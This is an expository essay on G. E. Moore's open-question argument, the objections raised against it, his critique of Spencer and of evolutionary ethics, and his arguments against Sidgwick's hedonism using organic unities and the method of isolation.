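Another worry is that Moore tests only a few definitions but draws a conclusion about all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the conclusion becomes more convincing as more of the leading definitions fail, especially if they all seem to fail for the same reason. This makes the argument more like an induction from examples than a proof, and a new definition would need its own test.

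### Definitions that are not obvious

A child may recognise circles long before she learns that every point on a circle is the same distance from its centre. The definition teaches her something, though it only makes clear an idea she already had. If correct definitions were always obvious to everyone who could use the word, as Moore's second premise requires, no correct definition could teach us anything. C. H. Langford published this problem, known as the *paradox of analysis*, in 1942. It was especially awkward for Moore, who spent much of his career analysing concepts. If the second premise is false, "good" might mean "pleasant", or something more complicated, without our noticing.

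Moore's defenders reply that the circle case is different because a child who has understood the definition comes to see that it says what a circle is. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that this does not happen with "good". Even people who agree that only pleasure is good do not come to feel, after long reflection, that "pleasure is good" merely states what the word means.

Pigden proposes a more modest argument that allows for unobvious definitions. If some competent speakers can clearly conceive of something being X without being good, this is evidence, though not proof, that "good" does not mean X. His example is Martin Luther, who thought human nature so corrupt that he would have found it ridiculous to treat our desires, even our desires about our desires, as a guide to the good. Luther may have been wrong, but he does not seem to have misunderstood the word "good". This argument has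 to be applied to one definition at a time, but anyone who offers a definition still has to explain why so many careful speakers fail to recognise it.

### Water and H₂O

A more damaging objection, which became influential in the 1970s, is that goodness might turn out to be a natural property even if "good" differs in meaning from every expression for a natural property. "Water" and "H₂O" also differ in meaning, and people knew what water was for thousands of years before chemists discovered its composition, yet water is H₂O. "Is water H₂O?" was once an open question, and chemists had to answer it by experiment. Moore missed the possibility that goodness could be similar because he assumed that different meanings always involve different properties. His own example of yellow now looks less helpful, because a scientist can say that yellowness is a physical feature of surfaces without claiming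 that this is what "yellow" means.

This objection allows a hedonist to claim more than that only pleasure is good. He could agree with Moore that "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning and still say that goodness is pleasantness, as water is H₂O. But the objection provides no evidence that the two properties are identical, so he would still have to show that they are. Chemists could test samples of water, but a hedonist would have to account for knowledge, friendship and all the other things that seem good for reasons besides pleasure.

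Derek Parfit, in work published in 2011, argued that goodness is unlike water. Our idea of water is roughly the idea of whatever makes the stuff in rivers and lakes behave as it does. This leaves a gap for science to fill, and H₂O fills it. Parfit thought the idea of goodness leaves no such gap, because to be good is just to be good, not to have whatever property plays a certain role. A naturalist is likely to reply that goodness does have a role, perhaps in explaining why people flourish. The two sides then disagree about the idea of goodness itself.

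Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered the objection with a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth. Suppose another planet has rivers full of a liquid that looks like water but is not H₂O, and its inhabitants call it "water". When they say that water is not H₂O, they are not contradicting us, because they are talking about a different liquid. Now suppose that the property that explains our use of "good" is making people happy, and the one that explains theirs is loyalty. We say it is good to break a promise in order to cheer up a sick man, and they say it is not. If "good" worked like "water", we would again be talking about different things, but we seem to be disagreeing.

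This is a serious difficulty for the comparison with water, but naturalists have several replies. One is that we might be disagreeing about what to do even if our words stand for different properties. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* offers an Aristotelian account of what moral words mean and argues that this account meets the conditions Horgan and Timmons set for a reply. It admits that this kind of naturalism faces other unresolved problems.

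### Russell turns the argument on Moore

Moore did not apply his test to all his own definitions. In *Principia* he claimed that "I ought to do this" means "this will produce the most good possible". Russell objected in 1904 that this definition reduces "people ought to do what will produce the most good" to "what will produce the most good will produce the most good", which is not all we mean. A person can agree that framing an innocent man would have the best results and still ask whether she ought to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell quickly persuaded Moore, who treated "ought" as a separate concept in his *Ethics* (1912).

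The objection shows that the test does not apply only to definitions of moral words in factual terms. If it separates any two notions when we can imagine one applying without the other, it also threatens Sidgwick's definition of good as what we ought to desire, even though "good" and "ought" are both moral words. Moore later allowed that a definition of this kind would not affect his main claim, which was that nobody could define "good" without using some moral notion. He still preferred to leave the word undefined.

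### Moore's second thoughts

When *Principia* was reprinted in 1922, Moore corrected only misprints and grammatical mistakes. He explained that once he began making other corrections, he would have to rewrite the whole book. He had started a new preface but never finished it, and it did not appear until 1993. In it he called his original discussion "a mass of confusions", though he thought it contained something "true and important".

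According to Sinclair's account of the preface, Moore was no longer mainly concerned with whether good can be analysed, and preferred to say that it differs from any natural or metaphysical property. But he had trouble saying which properties these are. He replaced the definition of "natural" he had given in *Principia* with one covering properties that belong to the natural sciences or psychology, then worried that this was still unclear. He eventually narrowed his claim and said that good is neither a "contingent" property, which some instances of a kind can have while others lack it, nor an "intrinsic" one, which partly describes what a thing is like in itself. He also admitted that "fallacy" was perhaps the wrong word, since he was mainly accusing people of believing something false.

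Moore now thought it more important that a thing's goodness depends only on its own nature. On this view, two exactly similar experiences would have to be equally good, wherever they occurred. This claim does not repair the open-question argument, and a hedonist could accept it.

### The argument today

Mid-twentieth-century philosophers often accepted that "good" is indefinable but rejected Moore's explanation, which assumed that a meaningful word must stand for a property. The emotivist C. L. Stevenson held that calling something good expresses an attitude towards it, and R. M. Hare held that it commends or prescribes. On these views, the question "It is pleasant, but is it good?" stays open because a person can accept all the facts without having decided what to favour. Moore briefly conceded that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own, but later said he could not imagine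 what had made him think so.

There is still no consensus about the argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Moore, revised in 2025. But Nuccetelli and Seay, in *Does Analytical Moral Naturalism Rest on a Mistake?*, report a consensus that Moore did not refute every kind of naturalism, although many philosophers still use the open-question argument against naturalists who rely on definitions. Nuccetelli, in *Open Question Argument*, thinks it still counts against Frank Jackson's view that we can analyse moral terms in purely descriptive ones. Naturalism still has defenders. Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, discusses a new book by Marko Jurjako that defends a naturalistic account of our reasons for acting.

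McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, says that the most influential recent defences of the argument appeal to the role of ethical concepts in deciding what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a "new open question" of this sort against Timothy Williamson, who holds that there are objective truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane argues that even if Williamson is right, knowing such a truth does not settle what to do. If this is correct, the difficulty also affects people who do not identify goodness with something natural. Someone could agree with Moore that a thing has the simple, indefinable property of goodness and still ask whether to pursue it.

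## Moore against Spencer, and evolutionary ethics after him

Moore looks for the naturalistic fallacy first in evolutionary ethics. *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia*, takes Spencer as its example because he was perhaps the best known of the many popular writers on the subject. Moore admits that Spencer was not the clearest example. Jean-Marie Guyau, a French philosopher then in fashion, openly took the ideal to be the greatest quantity of life, whereas Moore found it hard to say what Spencer believed. Spencer might have thought that nature had marked out the increase of life as our end, that more life was merely a sign of good conduct, or that pleasure was the real end. Moore found language in Spencer to support each of these views, though some are inconsistent with others.

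### Fittest to survive

According to Darwin's theory of natural selection, animals that happen to be better at enduring cold, finding food, escaping enemies or attracting mates are less likely to die out, and as their numbers grow they may crowd out other species. People also called this "the survival of the fittest", and many took it to mean that higher forms of life replace lower ones, because human beings had survived and thought themselves the highest species. Some believed that higher human races likewise replace lower ones, and cited the fate of the North American Indians. Moore comments that "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us", which is no evidence that the killers are better.

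Moore points out that "fittest" in "survival of the fittest" means only fittest to survive. If the earth gradually cooled, a species we think far lower than ourselves might outlive us, and Darwin's theory would explain that result as well as it explains our success.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most prominent public defender, had used the same example in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He blames the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best", a word with a moral flavour. If our hemisphere cooled again, he says, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. If it grew hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the creatures of a tropical jungle. In an introduction he wrote the following year, he adds that the survivors are best adapted to the conditions of their time and are the fittest "in that respect,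 and only in that respect".

Spencer already knew this. In his 1872 essay *Mr. Martineau On Evolution*, he takes responsibility for the phrase "survival of the fittest" and corrects a critic who had written as though it meant survival of the better. Size, strength and intelligence reduce an animal's fertility, so a species whose way of life does not require them will do better without them. Many parasites are degraded descendants of more complex animals, and Spencer believed that there were more species of parasites than of all other animals combined.

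This clears Spencer of a crude mistake but makes his ethics harder to defend. If the tapeworm's ancestors succeeded by losing their eyes and gut, natural selection does not always produce what Spencer calls "higher" life. He therefore needs a reason other than survival for calling more evolved conduct better.

Like Sidgwick's horseshoe crab, the lichens also count against someone who believes that whatever natural selection favours is in fact best, even if he does not define "good". He would have to say that if the climate became cold enough, a world of lichens would be better than ours, and hardly anyone would agree.

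### The step Spencer left out

In the first two chapters of *The Data of Ethics*, Spencer describes how conduct has evolved. He concludes that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as people become less warlike and more industrial, and as they stop injuring and begin to help one another. He calls such conclusions implications of the theory of evolution, and promises to show that they agree with the moral ideas people have reached in other ways.

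Moore replies that Spencer has tried to prove only that peaceful cooperation is more evolved. To show that it is also better, Spencer needs the premise that more evolved conduct is better, and the two chapters contain no argument for that. A historian would leave out the same step if he showed that towns had gradually replaced villages and concluded that towns are better places to live.

Moore claims only that Spencer must have been influenced by the idea that "better" just means "more evolved", since nothing else would explain how he overlooked the gap. He thinks Spencer's language is too loose to show that he firmly believed this, and he notices that the next chapter contradicts it. But Spencer may have overlooked the gap because his readers already approved of peace and mutual aid, and he relied on their approval without noticing.

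### More life and more pleasure

In his third chapter, *Good and Bad Conduct*, Spencer supplies the missing premise by adding the condition that life must be pleasant on balance. Moore sees that this makes Spencer a hedonist, but thinks Spencer's hedonism is inconsistent. As Moore reads him, the more evolved conduct is better if it produces more life and life contains more pleasure than pain.

Suppose that one way of organising a society would support 1,000 life-years (a life-year is one person living for one year), with a surplus of 1 unit of pleasure in each, and that another would support 200, with a surplus of 10 units in each. Life is pleasant on balance in both, and the first contains more life, so Spencer's two conditions favour the first. But the first contains 1,000 units of surplus pleasure and the second contains 2,000, so someone who thinks pleasure is the only ultimate good has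 to prefer the second.

If the smaller society is reduced to 100 life-years, still at 10 units of pleasure each, both societies contain 1,000 units, and a hedonist has no reason to prefer either. If Spencer still prefers the one with more life, he must value life for something besides the pleasure in it. Moore concludes that on this reading Spencer treats a balance of pleasure as a necessary part of the supreme good but not the whole.

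Spencer could reply that he measured life by its "breadth" as well as its length, and that the 200 happy years might be full enough to contain more life than the 1,000 dull ones. But if breadth means variety or activity, it can increase without pleasure increasing, as Sidgwick had argued, and we could reconstruct Moore's example with broad but barely pleasant lives. If breadth just means pleasantness, then "more life" means "more pleasure", and the study of evolution no longer gives Spencer a separate way to measure the good.

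It is also unclear whether Spencer held that the two conditions are enough. He says that anyone who believes life contains more good than evil must approve of conduct that fosters life, which supports Moore's reading. But he also says that conduct is good or bad "according as its total effects are pleasurable or painful", which is an ordinary hedonist's test. In both statements he sorts conduct into good and bad without explaining how to rank two courses of action that would both leave life pleasant. It seems more likely that he never considered such a choice than that he valued life for its own sake.

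### Was Moore fair to Spencer?

Moore says he can find no reasons in Spencer for thinking that pleasure is the supreme end, apart from one claim about what everyone believes and one argument about absurdity.

Spencer claims that everyone, optimist or pessimist, judges life by its balance of agreeable feeling. Moore calls this obviously false. For example, a doctor might think her life worth living because of the people she has cured, even if she has been unhappy more often than happy.

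Spencer argues that calling painful conduct good and pleasant conduct bad leads to absurdities, as in his example of bruises that feel agreeable. Moore answers that this would prove at most that pleasure is good and pain bad as far as they go, not that nothing else is good.

Moore suspects that Spencer also thought "good" simply meant "productive of pleasure". His best evidence is Spencer's view that virtue can be defined only in terms of happiness. Spencer could find no inner nature shared by the virtues on Aristotle's list, which include both meekness and magnificence (spending money on a grand scale). Just as saws, mallets and harrows are all tools because of what we use them for, Spencer thought that courage, meekness and the rest are all virtues because they lead to happiness.

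This is weaker evidence than Moore supposes. Later in *Principia*, Moore defines a virtue as a habitual disposition to do things that generally have the best results. Spencer could accept that definition, add that pleasure is the only good result, and reach his own view of virtue without defining "good".

Spencer did give other reasons. In most of his third chapter, he examines rival standards, including perfection, virtue and conscience, and argues that each depends on happiness. He asks writers who said that we should seek "blessedness" instead of happiness whether a blessed person's state of mind is pleasant, painful or neither. If it is pleasant, blessedness is a kind of happiness. If it is not, a person who is blessed in making peace must be indifferent to the peace or sorry about it. And if the blessed life were painful on the whole, people who sacrificed themselves to make others blessed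 would be suffering so that others could suffer too.

Spencer treats conscience similarly. He imagines an Englishman who says he simply sees that murder is wrong, arguing with someone from a society that honours killing. Spencer thinks the Englishman could defend his conscience over the other man's only by describing the misery that killing causes.

These are real arguments, but they have the same weakness as the one about bruises. They suggest that we would reject any ideal that made everyone miserable, and that people who live up to their ideals usually get some pleasure from it. Neither point shows that pleasure is all that makes an ideal worth having. In his own summary, Spencer describes pleasure only as an inseparable part of the moral aim, which does not make it the whole aim. So Moore was right that Spencer had not established hedonism, though he was wrong to say that Spencer had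 dispensed with the discussion.

Moore described Spencer's beliefs more fairly than his reasons for them. He says Spencer was "most clearly and most often conscious" of the view that pleasure is the only good and that evolution is the best guide to getting it. That view does not involve the naturalistic fallacy, so by Moore's own account Spencer's most common mistake was to leave his theory unproved.

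### Ways of using evolution without a fallacy

Moore uses the name "Evolutionistic Ethics" only for the view that we should go wherever evolution is heading, simply because it is heading there. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "evolutionary ethics", and Moore distinguishes it from several views that he thinks involve no fallacy.

Moore allows that evolution may have been progress, with later forms of life better on the whole than earlier ones, but this would not tell us what to do next. Human evolution produced language, but also large-headed babies and dangerous births. A person who counts the first as an improvement and the second as a drawback is already using some standard of good, and did not get it from the order in which the changes happened. Moore says that even if we are more confident that evolution has been progress overall than we are about any particular change, we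 cannot infer from this which changes were improvements.

Someone might instead hold, as Spencer mainly did, that being more evolved is a reliable criterion of being better, because the two go together. We could check this only if we already knew what is good. If pleasure were the only good, checking would be simple in principle. But Moore thought there were many goods of different values, and that anything as complicated as the course of evolution was therefore unlikely to correspond consistently to those values. He added that once we had listed the goods and compared their values, we would hardly need to consult evolution to work out how to get the most of them.

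Finally, evolution might tell us what is possible and how to achieve it, without telling us what to aim at. Moore says nobody can deny this. A doctor who understands how bacteria evolve resistance will prescribe antibiotics more carefully, because she already wants her patients to recover. But he thinks few of his contemporaries would have given evolution so much importance if they had expected only this "humble, ancillary" help from it.

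Moore thinks the fallacious view attracted people because they respected evolution as a law of nature. Natural selection is such a law, since it states what will happen under given conditions. But the development of human beings from simpler animals happened once, because the earth was in a certain state. Under other conditions the same law would make life simpler again, or make us extinct. Moore says that Spencer constantly wrote as if this development were a universal law. That is a little unfair to Spencer, who argued in *First Principles*, his general account of evolution, that evolution eventually gives way to dissolution.

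Moore also says that the fallacious view can rest only on a confused belief that "good" means "the side on which Nature is working". This is too strong, because a religious person might think that God directs evolution and would direct it only towards something good. Moore deals with theories of that sort in a later chapter. A person might also judge, after reflection, that more complex forms of life are better, just as Moore judges that the love of beauty is good. That would be an ethical claim rather than a confusion about a word, and we could test it by asking whether a complex creature in constant pain is better off than a simple one at peace.

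### Huxley's case for resisting evolution

Huxley argues in his lecture that the fittest may not be the best. He also thinks biologists are probably right that our moral feelings evolved, but he points out that our immoral feelings evolved too. "The thief and the murderer," he writes, "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Evolution may explain why we have both kinds of feeling, but it gives us no better reason than we had before for preferring one to the other. Likewise, he says, learning how our sense of beauty evolved will make us neither more nor less certain that one thing is beautiful and another ugly.

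This is close to Moore's position, although Huxley reaches it without any theory about the meaning of "good". He goes further than Moore in saying that virtue requires conduct "opposed to that which leads to success in the cosmic struggle for existence", since it involves restraining ourselves and helping our neighbours instead of treading them down. Such conduct is meant to make as many people as possible fit to survive. He concludes that moral progress depends on "combating" the process that produced us.

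Huxley had political opponents in mind. Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden* traces his public disagreement with Spencer to an 1871 essay. It connects the disagreement with the argument that governments should not interfere with competition among people because nothing interferes with competition among other living things. In the lecture, Huxley complains of a "fanatical individualism" whose followers seriously debated whether a community may make its members contribute to its upkeep. The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* calls the lecture the classic case against social Darwinism, the use of natural selection to justify letting the strong prevail in society.

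Huxley ends the lecture, in *Evolution and Ethics, and Other Essays*, by urging his audience to give up the idea that escaping pain and sorrow is the proper object of life. He did not want to replace the struggle for existence with a search for pleasure.

If Moore is right, the fact that nature favours something is no reason to support it or to fight it. Huxley's advice therefore depends on his claim that what natural selection rewards is mostly bad, which is doubtful. Wolves hunt together and many animals exhaust themselves feeding their young, so selection has sometimes favoured helpfulness. Huxley recognised this. In a note to the lecture, he grants that the ethical process is strictly speaking part of evolution, as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. That leaves him with the view that some of our inherited tendencies are good and others bad, and that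 we have to judge which are which by some standard other than whether selection favoured them.

His grandson Julian Huxley, also a biologist, gave the same annual lecture in 1943 and called it *Evolutionary Ethics*. He hoped to reconcile evolution and ethics, which his grandfather had set at odds, by finding a direction of progress in the history of life that people could adopt as a guide. But he knew that most lines of descent lead to extinction or a dead end, so he had to choose which trends to count as progress. His position is the first of the views Moore called harmless, and it has the limitation Moore described, because someone who values a trend for its results could have valued those results without studying the trend.

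### Wilson's sociobiology

Edward O. Wilson, a Harvard biologist, revived evolutionary ethics with *Sociobiology* (1975), a study of the biological basis of social behaviour in animals, including humans. He suggested that the time had perhaps come to take ethics temporarily out of philosophers' hands and have it "biologicized". In *On Human Nature* (1978) he proposed some initial values. The first was the survival of the human gene pool. He reasoned that each of us is a brief combination of genes drawn from a common stock, to which our descendants will return them. He thought evolutionary theory also supported genetic diversity, and he added universal human rights as a third value.

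He included rights because we are mammals. Mammals mostly pursue their own reproductive success and that of their close relatives, and cooperate grudgingly with others, so a human society that denied individuals their rights would not last. He said that intelligent ants would find the idea of individual freedom evil.

Moore's complaint about Spencer's missing step applies to the argument about genes. Even if my genes came from a common pool and will return to it, it does not follow that I ought to preserve the pool. Wilson also seems to have expected readers to share this value already, and most people do want humanity to continue. But they usually want this for the sake of the people who will live, not the genes.

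The philosopher Philip Kitcher illustrated the difference in *Four Ways of Biologicizing Ethics* (1993). He imagined that after a catastrophe the survival of the human gene pool depends on two people having children, and one of them refuses. If we must do whatever preserves the gene pool, the other person must use force. Wilson could say that human rights forbid this, but then he would have to weigh one of his values against another, and he could not tell from the facts about genes which is more important.

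The argument about ants is stronger if we read it modestly. Facts about mammals may show that people will resist certain institutions or be miserable under them, and anyone choosing institutions should know that. Moore said nobody could deny this kind of ancillary help. Kitcher similarly accepts that biology can explain how we came to have moral ideas, and that it can supply facts which, combined with moral principles we already hold, lead to new conclusions. But he rejects deriving fundamental moral principles from biology alone.

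### Ruse: evolution without a foundation for ethics

Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, agreed with Moore that Spencer's justification of morality fails. In *Taking Darwin Seriously* (1986) he argued that evolution explains morality and that morality has no further justification. Our ancestors survived partly by cooperating, and they cooperated more reliably because they believed they had real duties, regardless of what they wanted. In 1985 Ruse and Wilson had called ethics "an illusion fobbed off on us by our genes to get us to cooperate".

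Moore's argument does not apply to this view, since Ruse does not define "good" as "adaptive" or argue that we ought to cooperate because cooperation evolved. But for the same reason, he offers no measure of the good to compete with Sidgwick's or Moore's. Sidgwick had already argued that a belief's history does not settle whether it is true, and philosophers still disagree about whether an evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs gives us reason to doubt them.

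### Later attempts to avoid the fallacy

Other philosophers have tried to keep evolution as a foundation for ethics. In *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986), the historian and philosopher Robert J. Richards argued, roughly, that evolution has disposed human beings to act for the good of their community, that acting for the community's good is what we mean by being moral, and that people therefore ought to do so. He compared this "ought" to the one we use when we see lightning and say that thunder ought to follow.

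If the thunder does not come, however, we conclude only that our expectation was mistaken, whereas when a man cheats his neighbours, we think he has done something wrong. Richards's comparison supports the prediction that most people will usually help their communities, but not the judgment that those who refuse are at fault. His second premise also contains the word "good", so he still has to say what a community's good is. If he says it is survival, Sidgwick's objections to Stephen apply.

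In *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003), William Casebeer questioned the sharp distinction between truths about meaning and truths about the world, which he thought Moore's argument required. He proposed to explain moral facts by the functions that natural selection has given us. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why hearts like ours have persisted. Casebeer thought that human beings similarly have functions, and that we flourish when we fulfil them well.

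The open-question argument cannot refute this by itself, since Casebeer can say that goodness is proper functioning even if the words differ in meaning. Huxley's remark about the thief is a bigger problem for him. A readiness to bully rivals or distrust strangers may have persisted because it helped our ancestors, so it may have a function in the same sense that the heart does. Casebeer can answer that we have many functions and should consider how they work together in a whole life. But a successful tyrant may fulfil many of his functions well. To explain what is wrong with the tyrant's life, Casebeer would have to treat some functions as more important than others, and natural selection does not rank them by importance.

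Kitcher later developed a more cautious theory. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he suggested that our ancestors invented ethics to deal with a problem of living in small groups. They cared about one another enough to stay together, but not enough to avoid constant quarrels, and shared rules helped where their sympathy failed. On this account, people make moral progress when they get better at solving this problem, as engineers improve a tool.

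We can still ask whether it is good to solve that problem in any way that works. A group might end its quarrels by terrifying its weakest members into silence, but Kitcher does not accept that solution. He proposes that people should settle moral questions as they would in an ideal conversation that included everyone's point of view, with each participant trying to find an answer the others could live with. He does not claim to deduce this proposal from the history. People could accept it without accepting his account of how ethics began, and accepting that account would not by itself give them a reason to listen to the weakest members of the group.

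## Moore against pleasure as the only good

Moore's complaint about Spencer's missing step does not apply to Sidgwick, who argued openly for his hedonism. To reject Sidgwick's hedonism, Moore had to argue about what is good and not only about what "good" means. He thought claims about what is good could not be proved, so he relied mostly on imaginary cases. He thought Sidgwick had unfairly presented the question of whether pleasure is the only good, and that readers would answer differently once they saw the question clearly.

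### Two worlds that nobody will see

Sidgwick excluded everything outside conscious life before he compared pleasure with knowledge and virtue. He wrote that no one would think it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Moore quotes this in *Hedonism* and answers that he, for one, does think it rational.

Moore asks us to imagine two worlds. One is as beautiful as we can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in harmony, and the other is "simply one heap of filth". No human being could ever live in either world, so nobody will enjoy the first or be sickened by the second. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would do well to produce it rather than the other if we could.

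Moore admits that we will never face this choice. Our real actions affect conscious beings, and he thinks some of those effects always matter more than beauty by itself. He also thinks the beautiful world would be better still if people were there to enjoy it. But if the beautiful world is even slightly better than the filthy one when both are empty, Sidgwick was wrong to look for the ultimate good only in conscious life.

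An obvious objection is that Moore's example still depends on an observer. We picture the beautiful world as if we were standing in it, and he fills the ugly world with whatever is most disgusting "to us". Perhaps we are only comparing our pleasure in one picture with our disgust at the other.

But picturing something from a viewpoint does not put a viewer into the scene. We can picture a volcano erupting before there was life on earth, and correctly judge that the lava was hot although nobody felt it. So Moore's case makes sense, but our disgust at the ugly world may still explain our preference. If we were given only a list of every particle's position in each world, most of us would have no preference until we learned which world was beautiful. Moore could reply that we can't recognize the beauty from the list, and it is hard to see how to settle this disagreement.

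Moore's own definition of beauty causes him more trouble. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia*, he suggests that a beautiful thing is one "of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself". On this definition, calling the unseen world beautiful means that admiring it would be good. Moore says explicitly that this is not to call the thing itself good. So he needs another reason to think that the world's existence is good when nobody can ever admire it, and he offers only his judgment about the case.

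Moore did not defend that judgment for long. Later in *Principia* he calls the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim was among the book's most contested in the years after publication, and Moore implicitly gave it up in his *Ethics* (1912). There he agreed with Sidgwick that every intrinsic good involves some consciousness, and perhaps some pleasure. This did not make him a hedonist, because he still had to ask which conscious states are good, and why. Some environmental philosophers now hold something like his earlier view.

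### Pleasure without awareness

Moore next asks whether we value pleasure itself or our awareness of it. He borrows a case from Plato's *Philebus*, in which Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would accept a whole life of the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says that he would, and that he would need nothing else, not even his sight. Socrates points out that without intelligence Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself. Without memory he could not recall ever having been pleased, and without the power to reason he could not expect to be pleased in future. Socrates concludes that this would be the life of an oyster, and Protarchus has no answer.

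Moore argues that if pleasure alone is good, it is good whether or not anyone is aware of it. He thinks pleasure without awareness would be comparatively worthless, so awareness must be part of what is good. The argument does not depend on whether the two ever occur separately. Even if every pleasure came with awareness, a strict hedonist would have to say that the awareness adds nothing to the value.

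Moore concedes that this does little to weaken hedonism, since hedonists have generally meant *consciousness* of pleasure even when they did not say so. Sidgwick clearly did, because he defined pleasure as a kind of feeling, which rules out unfelt pleasure.

Plato's example also does not quite fit Moore's purpose. The oyster lacks memory and judgment, but it may still feel its pleasure at the time. A man with severe amnesia might listen to a song with delight and forget it a minute later. He could not say afterwards that he had been happy, but the minute still seems worth having. Most of us would refuse to live like the oyster, which suggests that we want more from life than felt pleasure, but this does not show that we must know or remember a pleasure for it to have any value.

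### Organic unities

Moore's main argument is about felt pleasure and depends on a principle from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. He says we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He calls a whole *organic* when its value differs from that sum.

Moore gives the example of being conscious of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it. Consciousness cannot be worth much by itself either, because someone staring at a blank wall is also conscious, and that is worth very little. But being conscious of something beautiful is worth a great deal, more than the two small values added together.

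Moore thinks other combinations work similarly. Two good things may be worth far more together than separately, and two bad things may be far worse together. Adding something neither good nor bad to a good thing can make the whole much better. He is less sure that adding something bad could improve a good whole, but he does not rule it out.

The parts of a good whole are easy to confuse with the means to it, because we need both. A concert-goer needs a ticket to get into the hall, and she needs to be aware of the melody to enjoy it. If the hall stopped charging, she could have exactly the same enjoyment without a ticket. But her awareness of the melody is part of the enjoyment, so she could not have the enjoyment without it, even if the laws of nature were different.

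Moore insists that a part does not become more valuable when it joins a valuable whole, just as a stone does not become two when it lies beside another. Idealist philosophers such as Bradley had also denied that values simply add up. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought the parts lose their separate identities in the whole, so we cannot work out its value from theirs. Moore thought it contradictory to say that a part is nothing apart from its whole, and his version of the principle lets us calculate the whole's value.

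Let *a* and *b* be the values that two things would have alone, and let *c* be the value that arises only from combining them. Moore calls *c* the value of the whole "as a whole". The total, which he calls its value "on the whole", is

*a* + *b* + *c*

Ordinary addition is the special case in which *c* is zero. In other cases *c* can be positive or negative.

### Why Sidgwick's subtraction fails

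The formula shows what is wrong with Sidgwick's inference about beauty. He reasons that contemplating beauty does not seem desirable apart from the feelings that go with it, and concludes that only the feelings are ultimately good.

Suppose pleasure alone is worth 1, contemplating beauty without pleasure is worth 0, and contemplating beauty with pleasure is worth 10. Combining the two then adds 9 to the value they have separately. Sidgwick in effect subtracts the 0 for contemplation from 10 and credits the whole 10 to pleasure, even though pleasure alone is worth only 1.

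The value lost when a part is removed doesn't show what that part is worth alone. Removing the pleasure reduces the value from 10 to 0, which makes it easy to conclude mistakenly that the pleasure was worth 10. But removing the contemplation reduces the value from 10 to 1, so by the same reasoning the contemplation was worth 9, and the two parts would be worth 19 in a whole worth only 10.

These invented numbers show only that Sidgwick's conclusion does not follow. A hedonist could say that pleasure alone is worth 10 and that both contemplation and *c* are worth 0, which also fits what Sidgwick observed. To decide between the two accounts, we need to know what pleasure is worth by itself. Moore complains in *Hedonism* that Sidgwick never asked this, though he had considered knowledge and beauty apart from pleasure.

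### Imagining pleasure alone

Moore calls his way of answering this question the method of isolation. To find a thing's ultimate value, we imagine that it exists alone and ask whether that would be good. He thinks this prevents us from mistaking something indispensable for something good in itself. For example, hardly anyone can live well without money, but a universe that contained only banknotes would have no value.

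He then asks us to suppose that we were conscious of pleasure and of nothing else, "not even that we were conscious". He says no one can think this very desirable, however great the pleasure. But we do think it very desirable to enjoy particular things, such as a friend's company. He concludes that consciousness of pleasure is not the only good, and that many states that include it as only one part are much better than pleasure alone.

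It is doubtful whether anyone can imagine pleasure by itself. We usually take pleasure *in* something, such as a taste or a joke, and it is hard to say what would be left without it. Moore says in *The Ideal* that we cannot compare the values of things unless we have them before our minds. If we cannot imagine isolated pleasure, then by his own rule we should not judge its value.

Sidgwick can also object that, by his definition, a pleasure must seem desirable to the person feeling it. A being aware only of pleasure, and not even aware that it is conscious, may be unable to find anything desirable. If so, the being Moore describes feels no pleasure in Sidgwick's sense.

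Moore could restore the missing judgment by asking about a being that has one unchanging feeling, finds it desirable and is aware of nothing else. This case is easier to imagine, and many people would still think such an existence worth much less than an ordinary happy life.

Moore's view of pain also gives his method of isolation some support. He thinks that intense pain would be a great evil even if nothing else existed. If isolating a feeling made it seem unreal, isolated pain should seem harmless too. A hedonist could answer that we imagine pain more vividly than pleasure and so underrate pleasure when we consider it alone.

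Moore also imagines someone who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, although none of it is real. He judges this greatly inferior to a universe in which the scenery and the people exist just as the person believes. One reason is that the people would be good in themselves, but he thinks the truth of the beliefs also matters. This case, a forerunner of Robert Nozick's "experience machine", is better evidence than one that requires us to isolate pleasure, because we can describe both sides of the comparison. If the deceived person enjoys himself just as much, something besides pleasure must account for the difference.

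### Can relations change a thing's value?

Considering a thing in isolation from everything else is a reliable way to judge its ultimate value only if its relations to other things cannot affect that value. Moore (1922) explicitly held that they cannot in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy this view had already shaped *Principia*. Earlier writers had talked as though a belief could be better for being true, or a pleasure worse because a bad person was feeling it. Ross agreed with Moore's stricter view, but A. C. Ewing argued in 1947 that a theory of value is better without it.

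If Ewing is right, we can instead say that the pleasure in the contemplation example, which is worth 1 alone, becomes worth 10 when someone takes it in a beautiful thing. The total is the same, but the extra value now belongs to the pleasure instead of the combination. Hurka has argued that the two descriptions can always be made to agree on the total, and that each places the extra value more convincingly in some cases.

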